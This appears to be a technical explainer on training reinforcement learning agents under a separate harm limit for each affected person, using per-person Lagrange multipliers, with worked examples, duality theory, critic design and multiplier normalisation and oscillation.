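# Training an AI agent with a separate Lagrange multiplier for each person's harm limit

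## A separate limit on the harm to each person

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. The reward is normally a single number, so anything the designer leaves out of it has no effect on what the agent learns. An agent that works among people can therefore do its task very well and still harm those nearby. One remedy is to limit the harm the agent may do to each affected person, and to train it to do its task as well as it can within those limits. The usual training method gives each limit a Lagrange multiplier, a penalty weight that rises while the agent exceeds the limit and falls while the harm is below it.

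### The decision problem

The standard model of an agent's situation is the Markov decision process. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, builds it from five parts: the states, the actions, the probabilities of each next state given the current state and action, a reward for each step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the state must include enough information that, given the current state and action, earlier history doesn't help predict what comes next. Bista's example of a failure is a robot that sees its current camera image but not its own velocity, so two identical images can lead to different outcomes. The same requirement applies to harm, so if a neighbour who has slept badly for two nights suffers more from a third, the state must include the first two.

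A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, by which the agent chooses its actions. The choice may be random, with probabilities that depend on the state. An episode is one run of the task, and its return is the sum of its discounted rewards, r_0 + γ·r_1 + γ²·r_2 and so on. With γ = 0.5, rewards of 2, 0 and 5 give a return of 2 + 0 + 1.25 = 3.25. Because chance makes the return vary between episodes, the aim is to maximise the expected return, J(π), of the policy π.

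A constrained Markov decision process, a framework that goes back to work by Altman in 1999, adds costs and limits. The costs can stand for anything. Here there is one for each person: a harm cost is a number recording the harm a step does to one named person. The policy's expected harm to person i, written J_i(π), is the expected total of that person's harm costs over an episode. The harm limit d_i is the largest expected harm allowed for person i. The agent's problem is then to

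maximise J(π) subject to J_i(π) ≤ d_i for every person i.

*CSPO* (2026), a paper on safe reinforcement learning, uses the same form. It first defines the set of policies that meet every limit, then seeks the best policy in that set, so a policy that exceeds any limit is excluded however high its return. *CSPO* discounts the costs, while *Human-Centric Active Perception for Autonomous Observation* (2020), a paper on a robot observer, adds them up over the episode without discounting. The definitions above follow the second, simpler convention.

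An ordinary Markov decision process always has a best policy that never randomises, but *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, Girgis and colleagues, 2022) points out that this is no longer true once there are limits. Suppose an agent can use a loud, fast tool that does a neighbour 6 units of harm or a slow, silent one that does none, and the limit on expected harm is 3. The best policy may be to choose between them by tossing a coin, which makes the expected harm exactly 3, although the neighbour still suffers 6 units in half of all episodes. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) stresses that a limit on expected harm is weaker than a limit on every step.

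### Why a cap on total harm is not enough

A separate limit for each person rules out harm that a simpler cap on everyone's total harm would allow. If two people each have a limit of 3 and a designer replaces the two limits with a cap of 6 on the total, harms of 5 and 1 meet the cap but exceed the first person's limit by 2. Harms that meet both separate limits always meet the cap, because two harms of at most 3 never add up to more than 6. The cap lets the agent offset more harm to one person with less harm to another, and an agent that maximises reward will do so whenever it can earn more by working beside one home than the other.

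*Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) compares a policy that is certain to harm one particular person with a policy that gives each of n people a 1/n chance of the same harm. If that harm counts as 1, the expected total is 1 under both policies, yet people feel very differently about them. A limit of, say, 0.5 on each person's expected harm would rule out the first policy and allow the second whenever n is 2 or more. The paper instead keeps the sum and adds a penalty whenever some group, which may be a single person, suffers disproportionately.

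Averages can also hide harm to individuals. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) gives an example of four patients who receive either surgery or medication at each of two steps. Surgery both times gives the highest total outcome, 30, but in half of the cases the patient does worse than on medication. Switching to medication at the second step lowers the total to 29 and the harm rate to a quarter. The paper's method subtracts a multiple of the harm rate from the outcome, which reduces harm across the population but does not guarantee a limit on the harm to any particular patient.

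### A fixed weight on other people's welfare

An alternative to limits is to include other people's welfare in the agent's reward. *Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) trains the agent on its own reward plus the rewards or expected returns of others, each multiplied by a fixed weight called a caring coefficient. A coefficient of zero makes the agent oblivious to others, and a large one leads it to make sacrifices for them.

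They tested the idea in Craft-World, a small simulated grid world inspired by the game Minecraft. In one experiment two agents each had to collect wood and a hammer, fetch the only key to a factory, make a box there and leave. Each step cost an agent 1 point. One agent followed a fixed policy, while the other learned with a weight of 1 on its own reward and a caring coefficient w on the other agent's. Three behaviours appeared:

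| Caring coefficient w | What the learning agent does | Its reward | The other agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.011 | leaves with the key | −24 | −123 |
| 0.011 to 1 | returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 |
| above 1 | lets the other agent use the key first | −33 | −25 |

The switching points follow from the rewards. By returning the key, the learning agent loses 1 point and saves the other 90, so returning it is worthwhile once 90w exceeds 1, or when w is above 1/90 (about 0.011). By waiting, the agent loses 8 points and saves the other 8, so waiting is worthwhile only when w exceeds 1. The coefficient can therefore grow ninetyfold between those two values without changing anyone's reward.

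Suppose a designer wants the other agent to lose no more than 30 points. The designer can't set this limit by choosing the coefficient w. The other agent's loss is 123 when w is below 1/90, 33 when w is between 1/90 and 1, and 25 when w is above 1. At exactly 1, the learning agent is indifferent between returning the key and waiting. The solution to the constrained problem is to wait with probability 3/8 and otherwise just return the key. The other agent's expected loss is then 30 and the learning agent's is 28.

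Putting a large weight on one person can also lead the agent to harm someone else. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) returns to an example from the earlier work in which Alice loses 20 points whenever someone walks through her flowers. With a coefficient of 0 for Alice, the agent tramples the flowers, and with 1 it takes a longer path. With 10 it gives up 50 points to build a fence, which forces Bob to take the longer path too. If Bob had his own harm limit, the agent could build the fence only if the harm from his detour stayed within that limit.

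The general difficulty, according to Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) in *Position*, is that a coefficient sets a trade-off, and the resulting level is known only after training. They trained a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into classes, whose average predicted probability for one class had to reach 70%. Of 20 coefficients spread over six orders of magnitude, the 14 smallest gave averages between roughly 50% and 54%, and the six largest gave 75% or more. They concede that a finer sweep might well have found a suitable value, but each attempt requires a training run.

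Searching for weights that work gets harder as the number of requirements grows. Roy and colleagues trained a video-game character to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying off lava 99% of the time and not running out of energy 99% of the time. They tried seven weights for each requirement. With one requirement, many of the seven runs worked. With two, only 2 of 49 runs met both requirements and still did the task well, and with all three, none of the 343 runs did. The requirements concerned a game character's behaviour, not harm to people, and seven values make a coarse grid, so the result is mainly evidence against brute-force search. The same search with one weight for each of ten people would take about 282 million runs.

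Separate limits also make it easier for others to see what the designer has asked for. Raising Ana's limit from 3 to 4 is a visible concession, and anyone with the measurements can check whether a policy respects the new limit. Lowering a coefficient also relaxes the requirement, but Ramirez and colleagues note that it can pass for routine tuning. *Human-Centric Active Perception for Autonomous Observation*, for example, specifies the same four scenarios with limits and with weights. Between the first and second scenarios, one limit falls from 180 to 40, while three of the four weights change.

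One advantage of fixed weights is that they give the agent a reason to keep reducing harm, however low it already is. Under a constraint, the agent has no such reason once harm is below its limit. If the limit is 3, an expected harm of 2.9 is as acceptable as none. Ramirez and colleagues accept that penalties may be the better choice for soft preferences or where no clear threshold exists, and mild annoyances may well fall into these categories. The case for limits is strongest where some level of harm is unacceptable however well the agent otherwise performs.

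### What the limits leave open

Someone has to list the people covered by the constrained problem, and anyone left off the list has no protection. The list can be longer than it looks. Alamdari and colleagues (2024) describe a robot chef in a shared student kitchen, where the affected people include anyone who later finds the milk gone and anyone with a severe allergy. Caring coefficients can cover people the designer cannot name, given a probability distribution over what they might value, but setting a limit for each person requires the designer to specify that person, or at least a type of person.

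Measuring harm requires deciding what to compare the outcome with. Beckers and colleagues consider two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. The first cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, while the second cures 80% and kills 20%, so a fifth of patients die under either treatment. Under an earlier definition by Richens, Beard and Thompson, which compares each treatment with doing nothing, the first harms nobody and the second harms 10% of patients. Beckers and colleagues also compare the treatments with each other, and get 16% for the first and 20% for the second. A harm limit of 12% would therefore allow both treatments under the earlier definition but neither under the definition of Beckers and colleagues.

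Harm may be hard to measure even when people agree on its definition. We can observe how a patient fared under the treatment they received, but not how they would have fared under the alternative. Li and colleagues therefore have to assume a correlation between the two possible outcomes, because it cannot be estimated from the data, and they recommend checking a range of values. Simple costs avoid some of this difficulty. Roy and colleagues use a cost of 1 whenever a specified event occurs and 0 otherwise, so a limit can be stated as a share of the time. A resident can understand and dispute a limit such as "noise above a set level in the bedroom for at most 5% of the night."

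Someone must then choose each person's limit, d_i. Roy and colleagues describe researchers who first ran an agent without limits to see what costs were typical, then picked thresholds from that range. That is reasonable for a benchmark, but with real people it would base the permitted harm on what an unrestrained agent does. The review *Fairness and Sequential Decision Making* (2023) observes that designers of such models do not generally involve the full range of stakeholders. Separate limits at least make it easier to ask the people affected what their limits should be, since each d_i is in that person's own units. Caring coefficients instead require a common scale for different people's gains and losses, which Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge is hard to find.

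### Ana and Ben

A small invented example can be solved by hand. An agent schedules x1 hours of noisy work beside Ana's home and x2 hours beside Ben's. The best schedule for the job is 4 hours beside each home, and the task loss, ½(x1 − 4)² + ½(x2 − 4)², grows as the schedule departs from it. Minimising this loss corresponds to maximising J(π). The policy is the pair (x1, x2), and because nothing is random, the expected harm equals the actual harm.

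Ana's harm is x1 + c·x2 and Ben's is x2 + c·x1, where x1 and x2 are the hours of work done beside Ana and Ben. Each hour adds 1 to the harm of the person beside the work and c to the other person's harm. The limit on each person's harm is 3.

With c = 0.5, the schedule (4, 4) has no task loss but gives Ana and Ben a harm of 4 + 0.5·4 = 6 each, twice the limit of 3. A cap of 6 on their total harm would rule out that schedule, but it would still allow 4 hours beside Ana's home and none beside Ben's. Ana's harm would then be 4, which is above the limit, and Ben's would be 2.

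A fixed weight w on both harms works little better. Each hour of work adds 1.5 to the two harms together, so the agent cuts hours at each place until the task loss from cutting further, 4 − x per hour, equals 1.5w. A weight of 1 leaves 2.5 hours at each place and a harm of 3.75 to each person, which is too much. A weight of 2 leaves 1 hour and a harm of 1.5, which gives up work that both limits would have allowed. The right weight is between 1 and 2 and depends on c. If c were 0.2, a weight of 1 would cause each person a harm of 3.36 instead of 3.75.

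## Turning each limit into a learned price

People with different limits or surroundings usually need different weights on their harm. Lagrangian methods find these weights during training, using a separate multiplier λ_i, also called a price, for each person's limit.

### The Lagrangian and the dual function

The method combines the task and the limits in one expression, the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − Σ λ_i (J_i(π) − d_i).

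The sum runs over everyone who has a limit, and no multiplier can be negative. If Ana's harm is 2 above her limit and her multiplier is 3, the policy loses 6 points. If her harm is 2 below the limit, with the same multiplier, the policy gains 6. Any such gain is zero at the solution, which is consistent with the constrained problem, where staying well under a limit earns no credit.

L is useful because it turns the constrained problem into a game in which we choose a policy and an opponent then chooses the multipliers to make L as small as possible. If the policy exceeds any limit, the opponent can lower L without bound by raising that limit's multiplier. If the policy meets every limit, the lowest L the opponent can reach is J(π), for instance by setting every multiplier to zero. The best policy in this game is therefore the one with the highest J(π) among those that meet every limit, which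 is the solution of the constrained problem.

Training reverses the order by fixing the multipliers first and then looking for the policy that maximises L. The maximum of L over all policies is the dual function, D(λ) = max L(π, λ). A policy that meets every limit has J_i(π) − d_i ≤ 0 for each person, so its Lagrangian is at least its return. D(λ) is therefore an upper bound on the best return the limits permit, whatever the multipliers, and the dual problem is to find the lowest such bound.

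*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) explains that the dual problem is attractive because it has only one variable for each limit and is convex, meaning bowl-shaped. Ten people's limits need only ten multipliers, even if the policy is a network with millions of weights. D is convex because, for any one policy, L is a straight line in the multipliers, and D follows the highest of these lines at each point. Small downhill steps therefore lead to its lowest point.

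### Ana's and Ben's multipliers

In the Ana and Ben example with c = 0.5, J(π) is minus the task loss. One more hour beside Ana's home lowers the task loss at a rate of 4 − x1. It also adds 1 to Ana's harm and 0.5 to Ben's, which costs λ_1 + 0.5·λ_2 in penalties. The schedule that maximises the Lagrangian balances the two, and does the same for an hour beside Ben's home:

4 − x1 = λ_1 + 0.5·λ_2

4 − x2 = λ_2 + 0.5·λ_1.

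Suppose both limits are active, meaning that the best permitted policy meets them exactly. Then x1 + 0.5·x2 = 3 and x2 + 0.5·x1 = 3, which gives 2 hours beside each home. The left-hand sides of the earlier equations are then both 2, so each multiplier is 2/1.5 = 4/3. Both multipliers are positive, which confirms that both limits are active.

The dual function gives the same answer. If both multipliers equal λ, the agent works 4 − 1.5λ hours at each place and D equals 2.25λ² − 6λ. This is −3.75 at λ = 1 and −3 at λ = 2, and it reaches its minimum of −4 at λ = 4/3. The best permitted schedule has a task loss of 4, so its return is −4, which equals the lowest upper bound. The duality gap, which is the difference between the two, is therefore zero here.

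When the gap is zero, the best permitted policy and the best multipliers satisfy complementary slackness, which means that λ_i (J_i(π) − d_i) = 0 for every person. Each person's harm is exactly at the limit or their multiplier is zero. The Lagrangian at this policy and these multipliers is the policy's return plus λ_i (d_i − J_i(π)) for each person, and none of these added terms is negative because the policy stays within every limit. D is at least as large as this Lagrangian, but with no gap D equals the return alone, so every added term must be zero.

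For example, if Ana's limit rises from 3 to 4, the best schedule becomes 2.8 hours beside Ana's home and 1.6 beside Ben's. Ana's harm is then 3.6, below her new limit, so her multiplier is 0. Ben's harm is still exactly 3, and his multiplier rises to 2.4.

### What a multiplier measures

A multiplier is the rate at which the best achievable return rises as the designer loosens that person's limit. Suppose Ana's limit rises by ε. Under the old limits, any policy's return equals its Lagrangian plus its penalties. The Lagrangian is at most D(λ), and these penalties total at most λ_1·ε for a policy that meets the new limits. So loosening Ana's limit can add at most λ_1·ε to the best return, and it normally adds almost exactly that when ε is small.

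Raising Ana's limit to 3.1 lowers the smallest possible task loss from 4 to 3.878. This gain of 0.122 is close to the multiplier times the change in the limit, which is 4/3 × 0.1, or 0.133. The estimate is poor for larger changes. Raising the limit to 4 gives an upper bound of 1.33 on the gain, but the actual gain is only 0.4 because raising the limit beyond 3.6 makes no further difference.

A person's multiplier shows how much the task loses by respecting their harm limit, not how much the person matters. Imagine a third neighbour, Carl, who has asthma and a limit of zero on harm from dust. If the job makes no dust, Carl's multiplier is zero, although no limit could be stricter. A multiplier of 50 may mean only that the limit rules out a large gain on the task. It would therefore be a mistake to rank people by their multipliers, or to treat a low multiplier as a sign that the designer can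 safely drop the limit.

A multiplier also depends on the units of both reward and harm. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) note that multiplying all rewards by a constant leaves the best policy unchanged but multiplies the best multiplier by the same constant. Multiplying a person's harm and limit by a constant divides their multiplier by that constant. If Ana's harm and limit are measured in minutes rather than hours, both numbers grow sixtyfold and her multiplier falls from 4/3 to 1/45, but the schedule stays the same. If Ben's harm is still measured in hours, his multiplier is now sixty times hers only because the units differ.

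Units affect training too. Measuring Ana's harm in minutes instead of hours makes the excess over her limit 60 times larger and the multiplier that training has to reach 60 times smaller. To keep training at the same pace, we must make her dual step size α, which sets how far her multiplier moves for a given excess, 3,600 times smaller. So using a single α for everyone makes sense only if everyone's harm is on a comparable scale.

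Stooke and colleagues deal with a similar problem by rescaling the cost's effect on the policy so that reward and cost have equal influence when the multiplier is 1. They tested this on a simulated robot with rewards at 0.1, 1 and 10 times their normal size. Training went very differently in the three cases without the rescaling, but was nearly identical with it. The experiment had one cost, but a designer could apply the same correction to each person's harm separately.

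### When the gap is zero

The gap is not always zero. In the earlier choice between a loud tool (6 units of harm) and a silent one (none) under a limit of 3, suppose the loud tool earns 10 and the silent one 4. An agent that cannot randomise must use the silent tool and earns 4. The lowest upper bound is 7, at a multiplier of 1, so the gap is 3. If the agent can choose between the tools by tossing a coin, it earns 7 on average and the gap disappears.

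Paternain and colleagues proved that this holds in general under two assumptions. Rewards and costs must be bounded, and some policy must keep every person's expected harm strictly below the limit (Slater's condition). The policy may be any rule that chooses actions at random with probabilities that depend on the state. The theorem uses discounted totals over an endless run, a slightly different convention from the undiscounted episode totals used here.

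Return and harm can depend on the policy in very irregular ways, so the proof instead describes each policy by how often it visits each state and takes each action there, with later visits counting for less. Total reward and total harm are weighted sums of these frequencies. For any two policies, some third policy has the average of their frequencies. So if one policy is best for one set of limits and another is best for a second set, this third policy meets the average of the two sets of limits and earns the average of the two returns. The best return, plotted against the limits, therefore never dips below a straight line between two of its points. Such a dip caused the gap in the tool example.

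Slater's condition also keeps the multipliers finite. Let ρ be the feasibility margin, the largest amount by which a single policy can stay under every limit at once. Switching from the best permitted policy to the one with this margin loses some return, and the best multipliers sum to at most that lost return divided by ρ. For Ana and Ben, the policy with the largest margin is to do no work. It stays 3 under both limits but raises the task loss from 4 to 16, so the multipliers sum to at most 12/3 = 4. Their actual sum is 8/3. As the margin shrinks towards zero, this guarantee disappears and the multipliers may become very large.

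A neural network can't represent every possible policy, but a second theorem shows that this need not matter much. Suppose the network can match any policy's action probabilities to within ε in every state. The dual value then falls short of the true optimum by at most

(B_0 + B·Σ λ_i) · ε/(1 − γ),

where B_0 is a bound on the reward per step, B is a bound on the cost per step and the multipliers are those for slightly tighter limits. With γ = 0.99 the last factor is 100ε. The sum of the multipliers also appears in the bound, so the same imperfect network can cause a larger error when many people's limits are costly to meet.

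Paternain and colleagues concede that most networks in common use don't satisfy this assumption, because they output only the mean of the action distribution and sometimes its variance. For example, if the action is a power setting, a bell-shaped distribution can't put half its probability on full power and half on zero power.

They checked the theory on a small grid world with two bridges. The shorter route crossed an unsafe bridge, which the agent had to avoid with 99% probability. When they computed the best route exactly for each value of the multiplier, the gap effectively vanished. Replacing that computation with a single learning step made the gap shrink more slowly, but the agent still learned to take the safe bridge. Forcing the policy to treat groups of neighbouring squares alike widened the gap, and with the coarsest grouping the agent never learned a successful route.

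Even with no gap, correct multipliers do not guarantee a policy that respects the limits. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) observes that, without a gap, a constrained problem should be no harder than an ordinary one, apart from the relatively simple task of finding the multipliers. In the tool example, however, the correct multiplier of 1 makes the loud tool worth 10 − 6 = 4, the same as the silent tool. Every mixture of the two therefore maximises the Lagrangian, including using the loud tool every time, which does twice the permitted harm.

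The theorem can also fail if the designer is unsure how the world behaves and wants each limit to hold in the worst case. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two states. The agent earns reward in the first state but must spend a minimum amount of time in the second, and the chance that an attempt to move there fails is between 25% and 75%. The worst case for the reward is a 25% chance of failure, while the worst case for the time requirement is 75%.

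Because the two worst cases are different worlds, averaging policies no longer averages their results. With a discount factor of 0.5 and a required discounted time of 0.1, the formulas of Ma and colleagues give a best worst-case return of 1.727 and a lowest upper bound of 1.755. The gap is small and disappears when the failure rate is known, but it means that a designer who wants worst-case limits on harm can't rely on multipliers to find the best permitted policy.

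### The training loop

*An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez et al., 2025) describes the multipliers' values as crucial to how well Lagrangian methods work, but nobody knows the best values in advance. A common solution is primal-dual training, which usually starts with every multiplier at or near zero and alternates between updating the policy and updating the multipliers.

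In each round, the agent first runs some episodes under its current policy. At every step, the system records the reward and a separate harm value for each person, because a total would not show how much of the harm was Ana's.

The system then estimates each J_i, most simply by adding up the harm to that person over each episode and averaging across episodes. This estimate is noisy. If the total harm to Ana per episode has a standard deviation of 2, an average over 16 episodes will typically be off by about 0.5. Using more episodes reduces the noise but delays the update, and reusing old episodes mixes in harm done by earlier policies.

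Roy and colleagues faced this trade-off when training their video-game character. When they updated the multipliers very often, using large samples with much of the data from earlier policies, the multipliers overshot and had trouble settling. In one of their two game worlds, they eventually updated the policy every 200 steps and the multipliers every 2,000, using only the latest 2,000 steps.

A critic, a network that predicts future totals, can supply the estimate instead. *Safety Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Active Voltage Control* (2024) warns that such predictions are inaccurate and can make the policy look safer than it is. A critic that underestimates Ana's harm would lower her multiplier when it should rise. Measured harm is therefore the better choice for updating the multiplier when enough measurements are available.

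Next comes the multiplier update:

λ_i ← max(0, λ_i + α (J_i − d_i)).

The multiplier goes up when harm exceeds the limit and down when harm is below it, and the max keeps the multiplier from going negative. This update is also a downhill step on the dual function D, because the slope of D with respect to λ_i is d_i − J_i at the policy that maximises L.

Suppose α = 0.1 for Ana and Ben, and the agent finds its best schedule after every update. At first both multipliers are 0, the agent works 4 hours beside each home, and each person's harm is 6. This is 3 above the limit, so each multiplier rises to 0.3. The agent then cuts its work to 3.55 hours at each place, harm falls to 5.325, and the multipliers rise to 0.53. After ten updates the multipliers are 1.23 and harm is 3.23, still slightly above the limit.

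To update the policy, the agent has to work out which of its actions to repeat. It uses the advantage of an action, which is how much more reward the action brings than the policy would get on average from the same state. Each person's harm has an advantage too, and a positive one means more harm than usual. The combined advantage is

A = A_task − Σ λ_i A_i.

Near the best schedule, an extra hour beside Ana's home has a task advantage of 2 and harm advantages of 1 for Ana and 0.5 for Ben. With both multipliers at 1, the combined advantage is 2 − 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the agent will do more work there. With both at 4/3, the combined advantage is zero, and the agent has no reason to change the schedule. The limits do not appear in the formula and affect the policy only through the multipliers.

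Finally, the agent makes actions with a positive combined advantage more likely and the others less likely. Any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can do this, because with fixed multipliers this is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. Each step's reward is the task reward minus the harm to each person times that person's multiplier. Stooke and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation, which limits how far one update can move the policy. Roy and colleagues used soft actor-critic and TD3.

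In the version that Paternain and colleagues analyse, the agent trains almost to the end before each multiplier update, as in the calculation above. This guarantees convergence to near the optimum, but every update requires a whole training run. In practice, the agent takes only one or a few learning steps between updates. The policy then lags behind the multipliers, and both can oscillate.

### One critic per person, or one for the whole penalty

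The advantages come from critics. For a person's harm, the critic predicts V_i(s), the harm the current policy will go on to do to person i from state s. After each step the system compares the prediction with what happened:

δ_i = c_i + γ·V_i(s′) − V_i(s),

where c_i is the harm cost of the step and s′ is the next state. If δ_i is positive, the step turned out worse for that person than the critic had predicted. The advantage is a weighted sum of these differences over the current step and those that follow it.

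A designer can train one critic for the task and one for each person, or use a single critic for the mixed penalty Σ λ_i c_i. The single critic takes less compute to train, but its correct prediction changes whenever a multiplier does. Suppose the current policy will cause 2 units of harm to Ana and 1 to Ben. With both multipliers at 1, the correct prediction for the mixed penalty is 3. If Ana's multiplier rises to 1.5, the correct prediction becomes 4, although neither the policy nor the world has changed. A critic trained under the old multipliers still predicts 3. Separate critics still predict 2 for Ana and 1 for Ben, and weighting these predictions by the new multipliers gives 4 without retraining.

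In the mixed version of δ, the penalty for the current step uses the new multipliers, while both predictions still reflect the old ones. This distorts the advantage, because the agent weights immediate harm by the new multipliers and later harm by the old ones. Just after Ana's multiplier has risen, the penalty is too small for an action that harms her only later, such as starting a machine in the evening that will run through the night.

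In *Why Dedicated Critics*, Yang, Huang and Wang (2026) prove that this effect, which they call target drift, biases a mixed critic, and that separate critics avoid the bias. In their experiments on a realistic simulated power system with several constraints, an agent with separate critics met the constraints and one with a mixed critic did not. Stooke and colleagues had already kept reward and cost separate because the multiplier may change rapidly, and Roy and colleagues had given each constraint its own critic for much the same reason.

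The same three researchers give figures in a follow-up study, Huang, Yang and Wang (2026), *Physics-Informed Graph-Based Safe RL with Constraint-Specific Critics for Community Battery Coordination*. Their agent controls shared batteries in an electricity network with many rooftop solar panels and electric cars. It has limits on three costs: how far voltages stray outside the allowed range, how often they do so, and how much power lines are overloaded. One version pooled the three costs in a single critic and the other had a critic for each. The rest of the system was the same. The results are averages over five training runs on two test networks, one with 33 connection points and one with 69:

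| Network and cost critics | Voltage deviation (×10⁻³) | Voltage violations (×10⁻²) | Line overload (×10⁻³) | Operating cost (Australian dollars a day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33 points, one critic | 0.52 | 0.58 | 1.20 | 1,409 |
| 33 points, three critics | 0.25 | 0.37 | 1.13 | 1,382 |
| 69 points, one critic | 0.88 | 0.79 | 1.28 | 3,118 |
| 69 points, three critics | 0.52 | 0.60 | 1.15 | 3,061 |

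Separate critics roughly halved the voltage deviation on the smaller network and cut it by about 40% on the larger one, at no extra operating cost. The differences in line overload are smaller than the reported spread of the results, so they may be due to chance. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of target drift, because pooling the costs hides which of them an action affects, and that could worsen results even if the multipliers stayed fixed.

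Both experiments concern electrical constraints, and neither had a separate cost function for each person. The argument about drift still applies because it depends only on the multipliers changing during training, and with more people, more multipliers change at once. Separate critics also let the designer see how much harm the agent is predicted to do to Ana, which a mixed critic cannot show. Training a critic for each person is manageable if the critics share most of their network, as in the system of Huang and colleagues, where each critic is a small addition to a common encoder. A critic for someone the agent rarely meets will still have little data to learn from.

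### Keeping the multipliers in scale

A large multiplier makes the penalty term and the policy update large, which can destabilise learning. Stooke and colleagues therefore divide the Lagrangian by 1 + λ. With several people, the natural extension is to divide by 1 + Σ λ_i. The task then has weight 1/(1 + Σ λ_i), person i has weight λ_i/(1 + Σ λ_i), and the weights add to 1.

For fixed multipliers, dividing by a positive number doesn't change which policy is best. It does change how strongly each person's harm affects the next update. With both multipliers at 4/3, Ana and Ben each have a weight of 0.36. The table shows what happens if Ana's multiplier then rises while Ben's stays the same:

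| Ana's multiplier | Ben's multiplier | Weight on the task | Weight on Ana's harm | Weight on Ben's harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/3 | 4/3 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 4/3 | 0.16 | 0.63 | 0.21 |
| 20 | 4/3 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 0.06 |

Ben's weight falls by about 40% in the second row and by more than 80% in the third. The task's weight shrinks by the same factor, so Ben's harm counts as much as before relative to the task. But if his harm is above his limit, the updates that should reduce it are now much smaller. His multiplier will rise in response, but only after he has suffered the excess for a while.

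Roy and colleagues normalise the weights in another way. Each constraint has an underlying number z_i, and its weight is

exp(z_i) / (exp(a_0) + Σ exp(z_k)),

a formula known as softmax. The sum runs over all the constraints, and the task receives the remaining share, exp(a_0) divided by the same total. Writing λ_i for exp(z_i − a_0) turns this into exactly the weights of the previous method, so a rise in one person's z_i again reduces everyone else's weight. The difference lies in the learning, which now adjusts z_i instead of λ_i.

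No weight can reach zero, because an exponential is always positive. Complementary slackness therefore holds only approximately, and even a limit that is far from being reached keeps some influence on the policy. The paper's formula also keeps every z_i at zero or above, so if a_0 is zero, each person's weight is at least as large as the task's. With ten people, the task can then have at most 1/11 of the total weight.

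To test the method, Roy and colleagues gave their game character an impossible requirement, never to touch the ground, for 7.5 million steps, and then replaced it with a feasible one for another 2.5 million. Without normalisation, the multiplier kept growing until the critic's errors exploded and the character's performance collapsed. With normalisation, training remained stable. This is good evidence that normalisation protects the learning process, but it doesn't show that other requirements stay protected while one is impossible to meet. The table suggests that they may not. If Ana's limit were impossible to meet, her share would keep growing and Ben's would keep shrinking.

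Performance on the main task can suffer in the same way. With normalised weights, the character could meet any one of five requirements when it was the only one imposed. When all five applied at once, the character met them but failed completely at its main task, because the task had too little weight while the agent was still looking for a policy that met every requirement.

Roy and colleagues solved this by making success a requirement too. The character had to reach its goal in 99% of episodes, and they gave the task reward either its normal weight or the success requirement's weight, whichever was larger. The character then learned to do the task and meet all five requirements. They describe the added requirement as relaxing the others during training. If those others were limits on harm to people, an agent failing at its task would temporarily give less weight to each person's harm.

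A designer can avoid the problem by dividing by a fixed number instead of the current sum of the multipliers. For Ana and Ben, Slater's condition caps the sum of the best multipliers at 4, so the divisor could be 5. Ben's weight would then be 0.27 however high Ana's multiplier rose. But a fixed divisor has the same effect as lowering the learning rate throughout, and it no longer keeps the updates small if the multipliers climb far above the cap during training.

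## Why multipliers oscillate and limits are overshot

In the earlier calculation with α = 0.1, Ana's and Ben's harm fell steadily towards 3 because the agent found its best schedule after every multiplier update. If the agent takes only a few learning steps between updates, its policy lags behind the multipliers. Harm then tends to swing around the limit before it settles, and people suffer more than their limits allow during part of each swing.

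### A running total of past violations

Each update adds α times the current excess to the multiplier. If the multiplier starts at zero and no update would make it negative, it equals α times the sum of all past excesses. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, write the update in this form. Control engineers call this integral control because the correction depends on the accumulated error.

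Suppose Ana's harm exceeds her limit by 3, 2 and 1 in three successive rounds and then meets it exactly. If her multiplier starts at 0 and α = 0.1, it rises to 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6, then stays at 0.6 in the fourth round. It is at its highest when the excess has gone, and it can return to a low value only after her harm has been below the limit for a while.

Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) explain in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* why the small steps can't be replaced by directly computing the best multiplier for the current policy. For a fixed policy, the best multiplier is zero if harm is below the limit and the largest value allowed if harm is above it. Ana's multiplier would jump between these two values whenever her harm crossed 3. Small steps avoid the jumps but introduce a delay.

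### A mass on a spring

Platt and Barr, in *Constrained Differential Optimization*, a 1987 paper on neural networks, explained the resulting oscillation by comparing it with a moving mass. They treated learning as continuous in time. Let x be the policy's adjustable numbers, such as the hours of work beside each home, f(x) the task loss and g(x) the excess of one person's harm over the limit. A prime marks a rate of change over training, and ∇ marks a slope with respect to x. The policy moves downhill on the task loss plus the penalised harm, while the multiplier grows with the excess:

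x′ = −∇f − λ∇g

λ′ = α·g.

Differentiating the first equation gives an expression for x″ that contains λ′, and the second equation lets us replace λ′ with α·g. The result, in the notation of Stooke and colleagues, is

x″ + A·x′ + α·g·∇g = 0, where A = ∇²f + λ∇²g.

This is the equation of a mass on a spring with friction. The last term on the left, the forcing term, acts like the spring. It pulls the policy back towards the limit, and pulls harder when the excess or the dual step size is larger. The middle term, the damping, slows movement as friction does. Its strength depends on A, which is the curvature of the task loss plus the multiplier times the curvature of the harm.

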